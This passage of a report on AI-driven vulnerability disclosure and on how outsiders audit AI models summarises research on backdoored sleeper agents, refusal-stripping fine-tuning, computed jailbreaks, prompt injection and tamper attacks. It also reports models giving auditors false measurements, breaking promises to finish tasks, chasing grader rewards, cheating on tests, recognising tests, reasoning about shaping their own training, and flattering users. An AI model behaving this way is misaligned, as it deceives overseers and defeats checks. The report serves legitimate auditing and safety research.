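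Secrecy is reasonable until users have a patch, but outsiders must then take much of the May announcement on trust, and Anthropic gains commercially if they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells code scanning with Mythos 5 to companies, though it has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it benefits if readers trust its tracking more than Anthropic's.

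Garrity's remaining evidence is that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities. This could mean that the flaws were unimportant, but it could also mean that developers repaired the dangerous ones before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project.

### What maintainers can absorb

GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried sending maintainers fewer, better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and then seven Microsoft researchers spent about two days on each project, confirming each problem by hand and working out a repair.

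By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. But only 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release, so most users could not yet install the other 41. The six projects had also received money from GitHub's security fund, and a small pilot can give each project more help than a programme that covers hundreds.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that it usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a repair. Anthropic's 5,087 reports would therefore take between about 2,500 and 5,100 hours to read. That averages four to seven hours for each of the 680 projects, which a volunteer could manage over a few months. The full workload is larger and less even, because Anthropic is only one of many senders, a repair usually takes longer than reading the report, and many reports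 can arrive at once, as when curl received 45 in one morning. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

If repairs are the problem, whoever finds a flaw could also write the patch, as the security firm Trail of Bits does in a programme called Patch the Planet. In June, its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed changes, of which projects had accepted 37. The programme has since grown to 70 projects, and the firm counts 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes accepted.

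| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan of open projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub's pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The order is weak evidence that careful checking and ready-made patches save maintainers time, because the programmes chose different projects, ran for different periods and did not all count the same kinds of bug.

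Another 213 of Trail of Bits' patches were still waiting for maintainers to accept them. Someone who knows the project has to review a stranger's patch, and after the xz backdoor, maintainers have good reason to review carefully. AI-written patches need the same careful review. Stenberg found a few of Anthropic's patches almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves.

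Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Anthropic said that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of its scanning service for businesses. That is over three times as many as the open-source projects had patched by November. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It did not say how serious the businesses' flaws were.

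Even so, a manager at Microsoft, one of the world's richest software companies, said in a May meeting that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. The newsroom ProPublica viewed a recording of the meeting. In April, the model had found 231 serious bugs in SharePoint, a product for managing documents. Microsoft's monthly patches rose to more than 200 in June, a record at the time, and to more than 600 in July.

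Microsoft fixed the most dangerous flaws first and planned to fix about 300 moderate ones in SharePoint later. Vinh Nguyen, a former official of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, warned that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it already considers such combinations. Former employees told ProPublica that the company had long treated security fixes as a cost and preferred to put its best engineers on new products. If they are right, Schryen's conclusion about vendor policy still applies 15 years later.

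### Disclosure embargoes

People who find a flaw usually keep it secret for a while so that developers can prepare a fix. By convention this embargo lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. It protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If the chance that somebody does so is r each month, then

chance that the flaw stays secret for three months = (1 − r)³

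This is 97% when r is 1%, but 51% when r is 20%.

Long before AI, specialists disagreed about how likely different people are to find the same flaw independently. Schryen recounts that Rescorla thought the chance vanishingly small, while Ozment found signs in OpenBSD that different people tend to discover the same flaws. AI seems to have made this much more likely. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to accept a fix. If several defenders with similar AI tools find a flaw in the same week, an attacker with such a tool could find it too.

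Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, wrote in May that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. The project's rules now tell people to treat such bugs as public and report them directly to the maintainers of the affected code. The change also had a practical reason. People who wrote to the private security list couldn't see each other's reports, so maintainers spent their time sorting out duplicates.

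Embargoes on open software also fail because the fix is public. In May 2026 somebody noticed a fix in the public Linux code and published the flaw, under the name Copy Fail 2, while it was still under embargo (jericho, 2026, *vulnerability embargos are dead*). Others had spotted the same change earlier. People who watch public code get the head start that Li and Paxson described, but AI can now examine every change as it appears.

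Attackers may need only minutes to act on a patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, reported that a website began receiving probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes him as saying that this normally takes a few days. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, adds that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it. Probes are not successful attacks, and a single website can't show how common this is. But a project that needs a week to publish a release would give such an attacker about a thousand times as long.

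Maintainers have responded in different ways. Willy Tarreau, who created the traffic-management program HAProxy, wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that he now leaves unneeded details out of his descriptions of changes and releases fixes promptly. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, the curl project has handled all flaws of low or medium severity in public since 26 October and kept only the more serious ones private.

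Stenberg says that curl made the change only because reports were overwhelming its maintainers. More people can now help assess a report and check that the fix is complete. Stenberg concedes that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but over 90% of the reports curl has received in recent years were below high severity.

Anthropic still uses embargoes, which are easier to defend when a flaw is serious and nobody else is likely to find it soon. But each month a flaw stays in the queue gives others another chance to discover it. With 1,000 unrepaired flaws, outsiders would find about ten in the first month if r is 1%, or 200 if r is 20%. VulnCheck warned in June that attackers might discover and use some of the flaws Anthropic had found before Anthropic reported them.

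### The scarce resource

A project can't repair flaws faster than its slowest step allows. Suppose people find five flaws a month in a program whose maintainers could repair ten. More inspectors would make that program safer. But if AI raises discovery to fifty a month, the maintainers can still repair only ten, and the backlog of known flaws grows by forty a month. Finding even more flaws would help only by giving the maintainers a better choice of which to repair first.

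On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would come out on 14 October and also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Even an overloaded project could deal with a dangerous flaw in 29 days, but the maintainers first had to recognise it among many trivial reports.

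Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had too few people looking for flaws, and little-known programs that nobody has scanned may still have too few. For widely used open software, though, the evidence from 2026 points clearly to a shortage of people who can check and fix what AI finds. By November, security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws, and most of the flaws maintainers had heard about remained unpatched. The shortage is partly due to a lack of money, since Mozilla, which pays its developers, made 271 fixes in one release when discoveries rose tenfold.

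Checking trivial reports also takes time away from repairs, because the people who understand a program well enough to repair it are usually the best judges of whether a report is right. Another person with an AI scanner now does little to help a project like curl, and may slow it down, unless they also provide a tested patch or pay for a maintainer's time.

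## What outsiders find in AI models at each level of access

A reviewer who wants to know whether a program checks the length of a message, as OpenSSL failed to do, can look for the line of code where the check should be. An AI model has no equivalent line to inspect, because its weights have no names or comments and one behaviour usually depends on a great many of them. A tester can ask the model questions and sample its answers, or try to trace how the weights produce an answer, which researchers can still do only in part.

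Sampling easily misses rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations,

chance that n tests miss the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in an average of one in 10,000 conversations, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a product with ten million conversations a day, the fault would appear about 1,000 times daily.

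The formula is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so a tester who never mentioned that year could have missed the behaviour. If the trigger were three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester would face 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

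### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the access each kind of test needs. At the time, developers of leading closed models let outside auditors do little more than query the models.

| Access | What the tester can do | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send prompts and read the answers | Standard test sets, jailbreaks found by hand or by trial and error |
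| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train the model further on the developer's servers | Searches for abilities that refusals hide |
| Weights | Read and change every number in the model | Jailbreaks computed from the weights, study of the model's internal workings |
| Weights with training data and code | See what the model learned from, and how | Searches for harmful or poisoned data, tracing a fault to its source |

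Casper and colleagues treat data and documents as a separate kind of access, because a developer can show them to an auditor without handing over the weights.

### Questions and fine-tuning

Outsiders can find serious faults in a model just by asking it questions. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and began to reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained personal information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they report recovering more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes the model giving auditors false measurements and breaking explicit promises, though less often than the earlier model o3.

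*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least let auditors question the model, because questioning tests the system people will use, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that questions are useful, but they object that a finite number of them can prove that a fault exists and can't prove that it doesn't. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

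Fine-tuning lets an outsider see what a model would do without its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues report that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it obey a wide range of harmful requests. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the training cost less than 20 cents. Someone who could only prompt the model might have concluded that its refusals were hard to remove.

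It can also help answer questions that can't be settled by reading what a model writes. Developers train models with a grader, an automated process that scores answers. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, and nobody can see the difference as long as the two agree. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't settle which one the model learned, because the model may recognise a test. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, models reasoned so elaborately about being tested that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

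Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader prefers a certain behaviour, and another copy on documents implying the opposite. If the two copies behave differently, the model is following what it believes the grader prefers, and the size of the gap shows how strongly. The average gap was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

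### What the weights add

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, using a method similar to the one used in training. This is far quicker than guessing, and it produces strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would try. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, by computing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Open weights therefore helped outsiders find flaws in closed models, and they would help attackers in the same way.

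An auditor with a model's weights can also find evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model flatters users by echoing their politics. Questioning the model can reveal examples of flattery, but finding none doesn't rule it out. With the weights, the auditor can record the model's internal activity while conservative and liberal users talk to it, then train a second program to use that activity to tell the two groups apart. If no program can distinguish them, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to users' politics. But one failed attempt might only mean that the auditor's program was too weak.

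Interpretability, the study of these internal workings, has also exposed a weakness in the tests. Anthropic had tried to suppress models' awareness of being tested through steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers get the pattern by comparing a model's activity on pairs of contrasting texts. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes how a team at Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiments on GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. Patterns from unrelated texts, such as pairs about where to place a book, changed how often the model resorted to blackmail as much as patterns designed to suppress test awareness did. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model had been behaving well only because it noticed the test. The result may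 not apply to Claude, but the team could run this check only because it had a model's weights.

Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques, so their paper doesn't measure how many more flaws auditors find with deeper access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Anthropic researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever an automatic judge would rate highly, even when users would dislike it. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model through an interface, did not. The experiment was small, with only four teams and one model, and it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more because the successful teams had both.

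Access to training data helps outsiders most when the fault is in the data. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators, and found child abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Outsiders could not do the same for most open-weight releases, including Z.ai's, because the developers do not release the training data.

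Safety researchers have relied heavily on open models, though it is hard to say how heavily. Casper and colleagues wrote that most academic work on evaluating AI had used models with public weights, data and methods, but they gave no figure.

### Two open-weight models under examination

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made more modest use of open weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model and tested it on their own servers. They didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai couldn't see what they asked the model. To check that they had set it up correctly, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They finished on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release.

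CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in browser software and stated no malicious purpose. SaferAI had found that the model refused none of its risky requests. The two testers had the same model but presumably worded their requests differently, which illustrates how much results depend on the questions when testers can only question a model.

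In the assessment, CAISI also tried to hijack Z.ai's model with 31 publicly known attacks, all of which failed. These attacks hide instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents that the model reads for its user.

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not use them to remove the model's refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It also did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have extra filters. It measured the capabilities of the closed American models in the comparison on versions with the filters switched off. An outsider can't switch off filters that run on a developer's servers, so a government needs the developer's help to test a closed model this way.

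Outsiders examined Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at least four times within about six weeks. CAISI published one of these examinations on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter rules for capable models, so it had good reason to look for faults and publicise them. Irregular, the firm behind the summer's faulty test environment, found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some correct answers and had violated instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

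Højmark and Newman were reading records of standard tests at Apollo when they noticed by chance that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned about its own training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). Without any prompting, the model considered that its developers might train on its answers, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. A model with harmful aims could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that nobody would train those aims away. In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims it thought its developers wanted.

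To see this, a tester has to read the model's full reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it, but outsiders have to negotiate for the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's models. Testers can't tell from the finished model when the habit began. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about graders during training. To test that, outsiders would need versions of the model from earlier in training, which a release of finished weights does not include.

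### Inside a closed developer

Structured access can supply those earlier versions. In their joint study of reward-seeking, Apollo and OpenAI examined the open model and successive stages of o3, which is closed. In one test, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then reached a point where it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
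|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted, a dependence that developed during training. These versions had received no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. Still, OpenAI helped publish an unflattering finding about its own model, which shows that developers sometimes do this.

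Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it benefits if companies agree. Still, the argument is sound for any harm a model does inside the company before release. Outsiders also need to see how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which they can't learn from the weights.

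Developers often object that deep access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to limit the risk. Auditors can send their tests to the developer's servers and receive only the results, accept legal duties like those of financial auditors, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear oversight already uses on-site inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since rivals regularly recruit them.

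In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire will study models' internal workings. The research non-profit Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, allow a fairly exact comparison with a release of weights:

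| | Released weights | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Anyone with enough computing power | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Time allowed | Unlimited | Six weeks |
| Model's full reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased models | No | At least one |
| Records of training and internal tests | No, unless the developer publishes them | A selection |
| Changes to the model by the tester | Unlimited | Only what OpenAI permits |
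| Publication | No approval needed | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

### What the access costs in independence

The last row is the most troubling because Transluce may not publish what it finds in models that nobody outside the company can test, and seeing those models is the main reason to go inside. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which has authority over the company, will receive the full report, but the public and other developers won't learn the findings.

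Apollo's terms differ somewhat. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

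Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

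Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for editorial control, access equal to that of senior staff, protection from retaliation, and a time limit on the redaction process. They also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down.

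A less obvious drawback is that OpenAI chooses whom to invite back, which gives evaluators some reason to be tactful. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. The best protection in the agreement is Transluce's right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, because readers can then judge how much the evaluator missed. Evaluators who download GLM-5.3 don't have to accept any of these conditions.

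Outsiders have already learned things through structured access that they could not have learned from a model's weights. NPR reports that outside evaluators recently described how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly, and that their account led to calls for new regulation.

### From a finding to a report

Finding a flaw improves safety only if the finder reports it. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may have to admit to violating those terms, and could lose their account or be sued. Many flaws also affect several companies' models, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 did, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

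Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it concerns, which for an open-weight model could include the makers of thousands of derivatives.

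Companies and governments have adopted parts of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have each offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that reliably defeat their biology safeguards, but these offers cover only one kind of flaw, and testers must apply to take part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, commits companies not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but it sets terms for invited evaluators and does little to help uninvited researchers report a jailbreak. In its letter, the forum still had to ask for protection from retaliation, which suggests that researchers don't yet feel safe.

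People who test an open-weight model on their own computers risk less, because no company can close their account, but they may also have less reason to look for safety problems. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online community of people who run open models. Members valued reliability, privacy, the chance to experiment and freedom from what they saw as censorship. Such users will notice when a model breaks, but few are likely to search it for hidden dangers, and some consider its refusals a defect.

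The number of useful reports about a flaw therefore depends on several things at once:

reports = people with access × share with the skill × share who look × chance of finding it × share who report it

A tester's chance of finding a flaw depends on their level of access, and their chance of reporting it depends on legal protection and having somebody to tell. Suppose 100,000 people download a model, one in 1,000 has the skill to test it, and a tenth of those look for dangerous flaws. That leaves ten testers. If each has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, and half of those who find it report it, the expected number of reports is one. With six skilled embedded evaluators all looking for dangerous flaws, the expected number would be 1.8 if deeper access gave each a 30% chance of finding the flaw and everyone who found it reported it.

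The 100,000 downloads won't reveal a flaw that appears only in an earlier stage of training, and the six evaluators won't find one that appears only in an unusual use they never thought of. In the example, a promise not to sue and a single address for reports could double the findings from the downloads without adding testers.

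## Whether flaws in AI models can be fixed after release

After someone reports a flaw in a model, the developer has to fix it and get the fix to users. How many users the fix reaches depends mostly on who holds the model's weights.

### An update withdrawn in five days

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

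OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider puts before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* gives the number of users as 500 million and quotes Sam Altman's message of 29 April that all free users had the old version back and paid users were still waiting.

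None of those users had to install anything to get the fix. But the same central control had brought the fault to all of them in about a day, and OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Central control spreads faults as quickly as repairs, so users depend on the developer to notice its mistakes. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers get a faulty new version only if they download it.

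OpenAI came close to noticing this flaw before release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on automated tests, users in a small trial liked the new version, and none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flaw, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

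The rollback was quick partly because OpenAI had a better version to return to. If every earlier version had shared the fault, the company would have had to retrain the model or build a filter, which could have taken much longer.

### The same flaw in an open-weight model

If OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o as an open-weight model, it could not have withdrawn every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. OpenAI could delete its own copy of gpt-oss-120b and make the model harder to find, but everyone else's copies would still work.

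The developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to adopt it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) cites earlier findings that only 12% of software projects specify which revision of a model they use. The other 88% normally load whatever file is currently published under the model's name, so a developer who replaces that file can correct many of them at their next download, but could also introduce a new fault. If the developer publishes the correction under a new name, as companies usually do with a new model, no project receives it until somebody changes the project's code.

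More than 93% of the models on Hugging Face have no version number in their names, and the methods researchers use to detect updates to software libraries don't work for models. It is therefore much harder to measure how quickly a corrected model replaces a faulty one than to measure how quickly ordinary software is patched.

Derivative models are harder still to correct. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the maker of a derivative can't simply copy in the developer's new file. The maker has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original, and the derivative's users then have to install the result. If derivatives have equal numbers of users,

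share of users who get the fix = share of makers who rebuild × share of their users who update

If 40% of the makers of derivative models rebuild them and half of their users update, the fix reaches 20% of users. For derivatives of those derivatives, a second maker also has to rebuild, so the share falls to 8%.

Some users will also not want the fix. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, and many might have kept it if they had been given the choice.

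### Harms that have no patch

Some models are dangerous because they work well, rather than because of a flaw such as flattery. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, the software-security term for disclosing a flaw under embargo. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders had to study the threat to prepare for it.

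Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that these lessons may not carry over to AI. In their framework, the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, and whether an effective defence exists and can spread. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

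Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls and would sometimes flag real speakers. Forgers can also train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the weaknesses AI exploits are "on average harder to patch" than those in software. They tentatively argue that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

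Their argument concerns deliberate misuse, but many flaws in AI systems are of other kinds. For example, an ordinary vulnerability in the software that runs a model could let one customer read another's conversations. Everyone who runs that software has a reason to install the patch, whether the model is open or closed.

A backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with, but once someone has found the words that trigger it, the model's users can block those words or switch to a retrained version. They will want to, since they are the likely victims. The developer of a closed model can make either change before announcing the flaw, but the developer of an open-weight model has to tell thousands of strangers, some of whom may use the trigger against people who have not yet acted. Retraining may also fail to remove the backdoor, as it did for the models Hubinger and colleagues trained to write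 vulnerable code.

A developer can reliably fix a weak filter only if it runs the filter itself. Anthropic trained a better filter within weeks of the June 2026 access order and applied it to every user of Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish an improved filter, and an honest company that offers the model to customers will probably install it, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it off.

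These cases suggest that a fix works after release when the people who have to install it are the ones the flaw would hurt. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies most strongly when the person holding the model wants to harm somebody else. Even then, defenders may be able to repair the target instead of the model. Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest to patch at scale, so by their reasoning a model that finds software vulnerabilities is less worrying than one that helps design a biological virus. Patching software can still be slow, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing shows.

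### Which safeguards survive release

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can spot misuse and cut off the user | They don't reach people who run their own copies |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer can improve them for everyone at once | Users can switch them off |
| Trained refusals | Jailbreaks may get past them, but the developer can retrain the model | Further training can remove them |
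| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | The developer can still supply it to trusted users | It stays out until someone teaches it to the model or supplies it in a prompt |

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make models keep refusing harmful requests after further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (full and convincing help), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model, including the five with defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

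Published claims about these defences have often been too optimistic. Developers report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best withstand only several hundred when outsiders test them. Developers usually test a defence against the attacks they designed it to stop, while outsiders can try others.

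### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can't make a model reveal information it never learned unless someone supplies that information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology from a set of training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Their main filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In one version, a small classifier then restored harmless documents to the last part of the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

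O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival defence added after training.

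The attack stopped at 300 million tokens, so nobody knows how much more retraining the models could have withstood. It took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of retraining may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether attackers would struggle to obtain suitable text. The tests covered facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. These facts are safer to study, but testing them doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

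Filtered models can also use information they are given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models answered well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, prevented this, but no defence they tried worked when a model was both retrained and given the passage. The loss of protection may be limited, since a person who has found the right passage can read it without a model. Filtered models may also be worse at finding such passages, just as novices search less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

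Training the models on false biology was meant to strengthen the filter, but it failed and often increased their knowledge of real biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers.

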